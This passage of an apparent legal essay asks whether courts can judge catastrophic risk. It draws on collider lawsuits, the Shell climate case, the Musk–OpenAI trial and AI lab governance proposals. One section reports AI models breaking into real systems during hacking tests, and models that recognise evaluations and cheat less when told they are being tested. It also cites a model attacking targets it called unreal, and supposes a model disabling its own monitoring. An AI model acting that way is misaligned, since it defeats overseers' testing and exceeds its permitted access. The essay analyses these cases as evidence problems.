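The Court had reasons to defer to the commission that do not apply to a lab, even though a lab's lawyers could say that a new model is also at the frontier of science. Congress had given the commission the power to decide, the commission had taken public comments and published its reasons, and its members earned nothing when a reactor got a license. The lab has the expertise, but it also gets the revenue from the release, like the company that owns the reactor. Courts don't owe that company any special trust when it says its reactor is safe. Directors can still invoke the business judgment rule against their stockholders, but that rule protects their authority to choose and gives a judge no reason to believe their technical claims.

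### The collider lawsuits

Courts have come closest to judging a tiny chance of catastrophe in a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator run by the laboratory CERN under the French-Swiss border. Before it started up in 2008, a few critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and two of them sued in Hawaii. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists," but she dismissed the case because the US government's role in the project was too small for the environmental statute they relied on to apply. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 2010 because the plaintiffs' speculative fear of future harm gave them no standing to sue.

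Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint the same year. It held that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough to support the complaint, because otherwise anyone could stop research by predicting a disaster. Neither country's courts held a trial on the physics.

Johnson considered how a judge could have decided the question and found the usual tests inadequate. One test for a preliminary injunction requires serious questions on the merits and a balance of hardship that tips sharply toward the plaintiff. The loss of the planet always outweighs a delay to an experiment, so the injunction depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge cannot determine that without understanding the physics. *Daubert* doesn't help much either. The only conclusive test of the critics' theory was to run the machine, and Johnson gave little weight to general acceptance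 among particle physicists because they wanted the machine to run.

Cost-benefit analysis produced even stranger results. If the end of the world counts as an infinite loss, the expected loss is zero if the probability is zero, but infinite if the probability is one in a trillion. Either probability is a fair reading of the physicists' assurance that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever."

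Finite numbers do not solve the problem. The federal judge Richard Posner had estimated the value of an earlier collider in New York:

$2.1 billion in research benefits − $1.7 billion in costs − (1 in 10 million a year × 10 years × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

Posner admitted that he had made up his benefit figure. Johnson substituted $3.0 billion in benefits and a loss of $180 trillion, which he considered equally reasonable, and found that the collider had a net benefit of $1.1 billion. The example lab's early release is just as sensitive to the inputs. With a 1% chance of an accident, it costs outsiders $3 billion on average, more than the $2 billion that the lab gains. With a 0.5% chance, it costs them $1.5 billion, and the release looks worthwhile. A judge could not use any current safety test to determine which percentage is right.

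Johnson proposed that judges examine the scientists' work and incentives instead of trying to settle the physics. A court would ask how new and unstable the theory was, how easily the calculations could contain a mistake, whether the group discouraged dissent, and who would lose money or a career if the project stopped. He took the idea partly from the investigators of the space shuttle *Columbia* disaster, who blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that broke the shuttle's heat shield.

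Such a court would have had much to examine in the collider's history. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces this assurance to a public scare over the New York machine. By 2001 new theories suggested that the larger collider could make one. Physicists then relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that small black holes evaporate, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. In 2008 they offered a new argument, based on the survival of certain dense stars. Johnson also objected that everyone who wrote the two main papers behind the 2008 argument had ties to CERN, and thought the same arrangement at a drug company would be a scandal.

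He also borrowed the point, from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, that an expert's estimate of a risk holds only if the expert's argument is sound. A judge should therefore allow for the chance that it isn't. Suppose a lab's risk report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the report contains a basic mistake, and the true risk in that case would be one in a thousand, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible mistake. A judge may be able to learn more about the chance of a mistake, for instance by asking who checked the report, than about the one-in-a-million estimate.

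A serious weakness of Johnson's method is that bias gives a judge reason to distrust an estimate but does not supply a better one. Almost every large project employs people whose careers depend on it, so a determined plaintiff could use the method against nearly anything. Johnson's own preliminary assessment looked "unpromising for CERN," and the collider has now run for years without harm, though that proves little about a risk he already considered slight. The method is more convincing for judging a past decision than for banning a technology. If a lab paid its safety reviewers a bonus for meeting the launch date, a judge could discount their report without knowing any machine learning.

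Johnson's strongest precedent for intervening is a 1946 case from Kentucky. A railroad wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountainside above the tracks might slide. The two sides called equal numbers of experts, and the trial judge refused to stop the company because a deadly slide was improbable. The appeals court reversed, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds." Taken literally, that principle would also have stopped the trains, since running them carries some risk of death. But the case shows that judges have acted on a danger they could not measure when the experts were evenly split.

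### Shell's climate strategy

ClientEarth lost the leading English case on a board's response to climate risk, even though the parties hardly disputed the science. The environmental charity, which owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court for permission to sue Shell's directors on the company's behalf. The judge, William Trower, refused in May 2023 without a hearing. After a hearing in July, he refused again and gave fuller reasons in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (Trower, 2023).

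Shell had promised to reach net zero emissions by 2050. ClientEarth argued that Shell's plan was unreasonable, partly because it set no interim target for the total emissions from customers who burn its products, which ClientEarth said are the vast majority of an oil company's emissions. ClientEarth asked the court to recognize six specific duties, including duties to base decisions on a reasonable consensus of scientific opinion and to give climate risk "appropriate weight."

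In ClientEarth's case against Shell, the judge, Trower, accepted for the purposes of that hearing that climate change posed material and foreseeable risks to the company, and Shell broadly agreed. But Trower refused to decide how much weight those risks deserved. English law requires directors to consider a long list of matters and lets them decide in good faith how to balance them. He quoted an earlier judge's view that courts are "ill-equipped" to strike that balance "except in a clear case." ClientEarth would have had to show that Shell's directors had no reasonable basis for thinking their approach served the company. ClientEarth's main witness on the strategy, one of its own lawyers, conceded that there was no single accepted method for checking whether a company's plan fits the Paris climate agreement.

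Trower objected to judges choosing among business considerations, so a scientific education would not have changed his mind. A Delaware judge would probably have the same objection to overruling a board that understood the danger of an early release and weighed it against a rival's launch. The exception for a clear case might cover a board that relied on a safety test nobody in the field trusted.

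ClientEarth also argued that once Shell had chosen its net zero target, a court could make the directors pursue it properly without questioning the choice. Trower replied that carrying out a strategy is also a management decision. A lab could use this reasoning against a stockholder who complained that the board had adopted a good safety policy but carried it out badly. The argument would be weaker if the policy contained a definite rule, such as no release before testing ends, because a judge can find that someone broke a rule without choosing a strategy. California's SB 53 may also legally require the largest labs to follow rules they publish.

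### What Stuart Russell could tell the jury

The Musk trial, which ended in a verdict that Musk had sued too late, is sometimes taken as evidence that American courts will not hear about AI's gravest risks. Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, to give four opinions:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- It carries substantial risks unless people learn to understand and control it better.
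- Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite those risks.
- The risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately.

OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all four. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she excluded only the one about catastrophe. She found Russell qualified to speak about AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it. He had not studied OpenAI's own safety practices, but she thought he could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit.

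Gonzalez Rogers excluded Russell's opinion on catastrophe because an expert cannot simply pass on what others have said, and because the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value as evidence. The opinion cited other people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and Musk's lawyers confirmed that Russell did not adopt those numbers as his own. Local News Matters reported that at the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer had attacked a figure of 1% to 3% a year over ten years, which would compound to between 10% and 26%. He said it had no scientific basis and might make the jurors afraid for their families.

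The judge was more generous to Musk's damages expert, who attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. That estimate was also imprecise, but she let him testify because he had explained how he reached the range, and said that whether she agreed with it was not the issue. She might also have allowed a forecast of catastrophe if its method had been equally clear.

Musk's lawyer tried again on April 30, before the jury came in, telling the judge that "we all could die because of AI" (NTD, *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, 2026). The judge would not let Russell discuss extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). She added that a federal court might hold that trial one day (NTD, 2026).

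The judge's remarks were about relevance. The jurors had to decide what OpenAI had promised, whether it kept the promise, and when Musk found out. The odds of human extinction would not have helped them answer those questions. If she had thought the subject too technical for a court, she would also have had to exclude Russell's views on AI's other risks. But he testified about several of them, including discrimination, job losses, and chatbot users who develop psychosis.

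A suit over the early release would be different because the danger of the model would be part of the claim. The plaintiff would still need an expert to testify about the specific model and tests at issue, which is more than Russell gave Musk. Russell told the jury about a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety," but he did not assess OpenAI's internal safety policies, as eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) pointed out. The Court of Chancery sits without a jury, so the judge would not have to worry about frightening jurors, but would still require the expert's own reasoning.

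### Why evidence about AI is unusually hard to judge

Courts have learned to handle difficult evidence about drugs and aircraft, but evidence about frontier models has further problems. The most basic is that the developer holds nearly all of it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, it found a fourth incident in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used its own model Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

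No plaintiff could have done that, because a lawyer reading one suspicious transcript a minute, without sleeping, would need more than 17 years. The court would have to rely on the lab's search, which the lab's own model carried out, or pay a neutral expert to repeat it. The episode also suggests that outside review is useful, since Anthropic noticed the gap while preparing to show its records to someone else.

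Former employees can provide some of the information a lab does not disclose, but not through social media. In the Musk case, Gonzalez Rogers excluded a former OpenAI executive's posts about why he had left because they were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true. The executive would have had to testify. A safety team's memo is easier to use because a plaintiff can offer it to show what the directors had heard, whether or not the memo was right.

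There is also no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. Regulators set one for new drugs, but each AI lab largely writes its own for new models. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026), "Developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended." The institute's tests indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

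An unusual problem with testing AI is that a model, unlike a car in a crash test, may recognize the test and behave better because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) cited a figure from Anthropic's published account of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one audit, signals inside the model linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. Cheema criticized Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even whether it made the behavior better or worse.

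A small experiment suggests that telling a model that it is being tested can change its behavior substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, but 7% of the time when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative.

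Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if flawed models can recognize the test. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and models without the flaw always pass. If the test catches 90% of flawed models, a model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being flawed. If flawed models usually recognize the test, so that it catches only 20% of them, that chance rises to 8.2%. The test report would look the same in both cases, so a judge who saw only a clean result could not tell which figure applied, and the lab might not know either.

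A failed test remains good evidence of a problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the Mythos 5 incident and advised evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a lab that excuses a bad result by saying the model knew it was only a test should expect skepticism. Directors who relied on a good result in good faith would still have that reliance as a defense against stockholders.

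### The early release, question by question

Suppose a lawsuit over the example lab's early release, which its safety team opposed, has survived long enough for the plaintiff to obtain documents.

| Question | Main evidence | Difficulty for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lab finish its tests? | Test schedule, computer logs | Low |
| Did it follow its own safety policy? | The policy, records of approvals | Low if the policy is specific |
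| Did the board know about the objection? | Board papers, minutes, emails, testimony | Low |
| Would the missing tests have revealed the problem? | Expert evidence, new tests on the saved model | High |
| How likely did an accident look at the time? | Test results, expert evidence | High |
| Was the remaining risk acceptable? | No evidence can settle it | High, but mostly not for technical reasons |

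Judges routinely answer questions like the first three. They may have to learn some technical terms, and the lab may argue that an unfinished test was a duplicate or that "testing" in its policy meant something narrower, but these are disputes about documents and witnesses. The judge in the second Boeing case did not need to know how to design an airplane to determine what the directors had heard about factory defects and how they had responded.

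These are also the questions that matter most in a stockholder's suit. The judge would need enough technical background to see why the objection was important, which is about as much as Leventhal expected judges to learn. If the safety team had written that the model sometimes disabled its own monitoring, for example, someone would have to explain to the judge what monitoring does.

It is harder to say whether the missing tests would have revealed the problem. But if the lab has kept an exact copy of the model, a neutral expert can run the skipped tests on it months later. Many other technologies don't allow this; investigators cannot fly a crashed airplane again, for example. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar when they repeated the Mythos 5 evaluation in simulation. The new result would not be conclusive, since the model might recognize the test and the original team might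 have run it differently. To make such testing possible, a court should order the lab to preserve the model and its test environment as soon as a suit begins.

An estimate of how likely the accident looked in advance will probably remain a range, though a judge can reject the extremes. If the lab's own researchers put the chance between 0.5% and 3% before the launch, an executive's testimony that everyone considered it negligible would not be believable. But the release looks worthwhile at 0.5% and not at 3%, so narrowing the estimate to that range would not resolve the main dispute.

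Whether the remaining risk was acceptable depends on how people value other people's safety. Johnson reports that the physicists who assessed the New York collider were comfortable with a bound of one in 5,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth, and he doubted that most other people would be. Their training qualified them to assess that number but not to decide whether humanity should accept the risk. A Delaware judge hearing a stockholder's claim could usually avoid deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The jury in an injured person's negligence suit would have to decide, but juries already do this for cars and medicines.

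## Proposals for closer review and the case for deference

In a stockholder's suit over a model's release, a judge normally considers only whether the directors were informed, honest and free of conflicts. Some legal scholars think decisions about frontier models call for more than that. They want courts to examine how a lab reaches its decisions, or they want new bodies and new pressure that would make the lab decide differently, but they mostly do not want judges to decide how safe a model should be.

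### Reviewing how a lab decides

On the day Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argued in Fortune that the trial had focused on the wrong question. He said Musk and Sam Altman had each presented himself as the person who would keep AI safe. Gadinis doesn't trust corporate forms to keep it safe either, because OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he thinks the company's need for capital outweighed that power. He also doesn't expect Congress to keep up. Since companies are writing the rules of AI themselves, he wants the law to govern how they write them, through a "social business judgment standard."

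A lab would have to take expert advice when setting its safety policy and document the process, including who made the decisions and why. Senior officers would be accountable for carrying out the policy when a model crossed a capability threshold. The lab would also audit its own compliance and report the results to an independent, expert board committee.

Suppose the example lab had no rule about who could override its safety team, and the directors approved the early release after a phone call with the chief executive. Under current law, a stockholder would have to show gross negligence, and even then the exculpation clause would spare the directors from damages. Under Gadinis's standard, the lack of a procedure would be the fault, and the stockholder could prove it from the lab's own policies. But if the lab had followed a written procedure and recorded why it overrode the objection, the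 stockholder would lose under either standard.

Gadinis does not say how strict the review should be. He notes that courts already review how diligently directors handled decisions such as selling the company or dismissing its chief executive. But Delaware courts review a sale of control for reasonableness and give ordinary deference to a firing. Very little would change if courts treated a model release like a firing, but if they treated it like a sale, directors would have to defend their process as reasonable, much as under the "PBC" enhanced scrutiny that Cook left open for takeovers.

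The essay also leaves open who could sue and what a court could order, which may matter more than the standard itself. If the same stockholders had to enforce the standard against directors protected by the same exculpation clause, they could win little more than an order to reconsider.

### A safety committee required by law

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that their unusual structures had not settled the conflict between mission and profit. They cited the 2024 resignations of safety researchers at OpenAI as evidence. They propose a more conventional board, but state corporate law would also require AI startups to have a board committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would oversee safety audits and recommend a compliance framework to the full board. The National Venture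 Capital Association, a trade group for startup investors, might publish a list of candidates.

Fan and Nguyen's model is the audit committee at public companies. The comparison is looser than they suggest, because the federal regulation they cite requires companies to disclose whether they have an audit committee, while the requirement to have one comes mostly from stock exchange rules. Delaware's corporation law does not require a board to have any particular committee, so their amendment would be a real change.

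Anthropic would not have met the requirement in late October, when its safety and risk committee had only two members. The proposal covers only startups, so it would not apply to Google or Meta.

The requirement would help a stockholder who brought an oversight claim against a board with no safety committee. The Blue Bell plaintiffs had to persuade a court that food safety was "mission critical" to an ice cream company. A lab without the required committee would be breaking the law, and directors who knew that would be acting in bad faith. The committee would also produce evidence, because stockholders can inspect papers that directors received for an action by the board or a committee. A safety memo that the committee considered before voting on the compliance framework would probably be available, and an expert director would have trouble claiming not to have understood it.

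Once the committee exists and meets regularly, though, it becomes the directors' best defense, as Boeing's did. Its members would also owe the same duties as other directors. Fan and Nguyen say the committee would make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders," which would not require it to consider harm to outsiders.

### Pressure from the stock market

Lévesque compared an ordinary corporation (Google's parent), OpenAI's changing structure and Anthropic's trust, and found that all three companies ended up following the market. She attributes this to the cost of AI, because a lab that must keep raising money has to keep investors happy, whatever its charter commits it to. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

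She expects public listings to weaken the companies' missions further. But *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque's summary of her report, adds that a listing allows shareholder activism and brings stricter accountability under securities law, which advocacy groups can use.

Neither method requires judges to change the business judgment rule. In a securities suit over the safety cut, the court would decide whether the lab told investors the truth about its safety spending, which is far easier than deciding whether the cut was wise. The lab could avoid such a suit by promising less. Once a company is listed, activists can also buy enough stock to bring a balancing claim. They will seldom win a vote at Anthropic, where the founders normally control the outcome, but they may still embarrass the board.

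### The skeptics

Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that special corporate forms add little in either direction. Directors of an ordinary corporation can already defend caution as good business. A startup can also ask its investors to promise not to sue over particular decisions. Delaware courts will enforce such promises if they are narrow and reasonable, but not to excuse deliberate disloyalty. Venture capitalists rarely sue founders anyway, because other founders would stop taking their money.

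Weiss thinks the public benefit form gives stockholders almost no enforcement power over directors who neglect safety beyond what a charter or contract could provide at an ordinary company. He also sees drawbacks in giving control to outsiders with no financial stake. A lab may release a dangerous model because its managers are greedy or because they failed to understand the danger. Disinterested outsiders help guard against greed, but they usually know less about the technology than the founders. Investors may demand better terms to accept their control, or invest elsewhere, and the public could lose useful technology.

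Weiss wrote mainly about startups, and Anthropic's listing weakens two of his arguments. People who buy its stock on Nasdaq don't sign a promise not to sue, and they have no reputation among founders to protect. He also concedes that such promises would not protect directors who deliberately sacrificed stockholders' wealth for safety. The public benefit form helps most in that version of the withheld-model scenario. His broader advice, to look at who actually has power over a lab, holds up better.

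Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, centers his argument on market pressure. In 2020 he and Lucian Bebchuk argued that directors put stockholders first because investors appoint them and their pay often depends on the share price. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023 he wrote that, given the cash an AI lab needs, even "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive." He returned to the subject in Frazier's 2026 interview, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, about what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

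The pressure can also come from employees and suppliers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, blames those with a large stake in a lab's future profits, whom it calls "superstakeholders." A lab can shield its board from investors' votes and still depend on researchers who want their stock to rise and on a technology company that provides the computing power. At OpenAI in 2023, both groups helped reverse the board's decision without a lawsuit.

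If this is right, stricter review would burden directors who may have little freedom to resist, but it might still help them. A director who tells the company's largest supplier that a launch would be illegal has a stronger position than one who says that the board, on balance, prefers to wait. Directors can say this only if their legal duty is fairly definite, because if the duty is to weigh everything, the supplier can argue that the board should give some considerations more weight.

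Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, worry that boards may resist commercial pressure too much, as well as give in to it, which is the usual criticism. They study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, who can override investors and choose their own successors. They argue that such guardians may go too far because investors cannot remove them and no pay scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity.

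Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the partner what it needed to keep selling in Israel permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, which nearly destroyed OpenAI and ended with Altman back in charge and prominent safety researchers leaving.

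They therefore prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the trustees. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect that investors won't use it when humanity is truly in danger, but that the threat of it will keep trustees reasonable.

Two failures among three companies are thin evidence, and a dispute over where to sell ice cream is a weak guide to how directors would handle a dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee has since asked for delays without provoking a revolt. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. The kill switch also depends on investors' judgment, since investors could use it to remove trustees who had correctly seen a danger that the investors did not believe in. Still, Fried and Reiter's warning is a real problem for anyone who favors both independent guardians and judicial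 deference, because a board that investors cannot remove and judges will not review is accountable to almost nobody.

### Four objections to closer review

Closer review of releases could bring closer review of delays, which might hurt careful labs more than reckless ones. A stockholder can easily show the revenue that a withheld model would have earned, but directors cannot point to an accident that never happened. A standard that covers only process reduces this danger, because a careful board can explain its reasons as easily as a reckless one. Lawmakers could also limit the stricter review to decisions to release. OpenAI's charter already leans that way, since the text that Fried and Reiter quote says directors have no liability for putting the mission first on safety issues. A one-sided rule might tempt a chief executive to describe a commercial failure as a safety decision. But stockholders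 would lose little if the product was going to fail anyway, and the usual conflict rules would still cover a delay that helped an affiliate.

Boards and their lawyers would respond to any process standard with paperwork. This has some value, since somebody has to sign it and a regulator can read it later, but a better standard would also require things that a lawyer cannot produce alone. For example, the directors might have to receive the safety team's objection in its original words and hear from its author without the chief executive in the room. The lab might have to keep anyone with a launch bonus from approving the risk report. A judge could check whether these requirements were met, and the lab would have to change its practices to comply. Process review would still not stop a board from hearing the objection and releasing a bad model anyway.

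Companies could also reincorporate in another state. Delaware relaxed its rules on conflicts of interest in 2025 after companies had begun to leave, and imposing stricter duties on its most valuable AI companies would risk driving them out. This is a serious objection to Fan and Nguyen's committee, which depends on the law of the state that issued the charter. The answer is to impose the requirement outside state corporate law. Nasdaq could require the AI developers it lists to have safety committees, as it already requires audit committees, and Congress could cover developers that Nasdaq does not list. Safety statutes like California's apply regardless of where a lab is incorporated, so a lab could not avoid them by converting to a Texas or Nevada corporation.

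The last objection, that regulators are better placed than judges, is mostly right about harm to outsiders. An agency can act before a release, hire specialists and apply the same rule to every lab. A judge hears one dispute, usually after the loss, between parties who may not care about the public. Fried and Reiter add that careful governance at one or two labs may achieve little if less careful rivals take the business those labs turn down.

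Gadinis replies that regulators are years behind and that courts already know how to review a board's process. That is a good reason not to wait for an agency, but it does not make a stockholder suit a good substitute for one. Even under stricter review, the judge would ask whether the directors had properly served the company, and the early release was a good bet for its stockholders. An agency could instead decide which tests a frontier model needs, leaving a court to decide whether the lab ran them.

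### Rules that leave deference alone

Courts defer to directors on choices within the directors' power, but directors have no discretion to break the company's charter, a binding contract or a statute. Anyone who wants more control over a lab can therefore write a definite rule into one of these without changing the business judgment rule.

Suppose a rule barred the example lab from releasing a new frontier model before finishing a listed set of tests, unless its safety committee approved an exception in writing. The lab could put the rule in its charter or in a contract, or a legislature could impose it.

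| Proposal | What a judge would ask | Who could sue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social business judgment standard | Was the lab's process good enough? | Not specified | The answer depends on how strict the court is |
| Mandatory safety committee | Does the committee exist, and are its members independent experts? | Stockholders | Says little about any one release |
| Testing rule in the charter | Did the lab finish the tests or get written approval? | Stockholders | The board and stockholders can amend it |
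| Testing rule in a contract | The same | The named enforcer | The parties can renegotiate it |
| Testing rule in a statute | The same | Usually the attorney general | The list of tests may go out of date |

The testing rule, wherever it appeared, would give a judge the clearest question. In the early release, six weeks of tests were unfinished, so the judge would have to decide whether those tests were on the list and whether the committee had approved the exception. The judge would not have to estimate the chance of an accident or decide how much risk was acceptable.

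OpenAI's charter is less precise, because it sets out what directors are to consider on "safety and security issues" but not what they must do. Fried and Reiter point out that the attorneys general made it somewhat clearer by defining that phrase to include all actions and decisions of the safety committee's members. A judge could apply the rule fairly easily where the committee had acted. But the people who agreed to a rule can usually change it. In Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Fried says that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their terms.

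A contract with an outsider is harder for the lab to change alone. Weiss points to section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a company agree with a stockholder not to take certain actions without a named person's consent. The example lab could sell a single share to a safety organization and sign such an agreement. Weiss warns that other stockholders might argue that the directors have a duty to break the contract if keeping it costs too much. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have a good answer, since the contract serves the purpose in the charter.

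The choice of enforcer matters at least as much as the wording. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI’s Social Purpose* (2024) argues that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits, so a lab that wants people to believe in its mission must give outsiders "actionable powers." Anthropic gave stockholders the right to enforce its trust. But *Amoral Drift* notes that stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, though presumably not those who allow an unsafe but profitable strategy. A better enforcer would earn nothing from a launch, and it would need access to the test records and enough money to sue.

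An enforcer with a general veto over releases would be another of Fried and Reiter's guardians. An enforcer who could only ask a court to apply the testing rule would have much less power, because a judge would decide whether the lab had broken it. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had no such limit when they acted on their own reading of a "social mission."

A statute has the widest reach because it can bind every lab that operates in the state. SB 53 comes close to imposing a testing rule by requiring the largest labs to follow their own published frameworks, but it lets them rewrite those frameworks first. Lawmakers could prevent this by listing minimum tests that a lab cannot remove. The list would have to be kept current, because a lab could pass every test on an outdated list and still release a model with a danger that nobody had thought to test for. Courts should not try to revise the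 list, and a legislature could not do so every few months, but a technical agency could.
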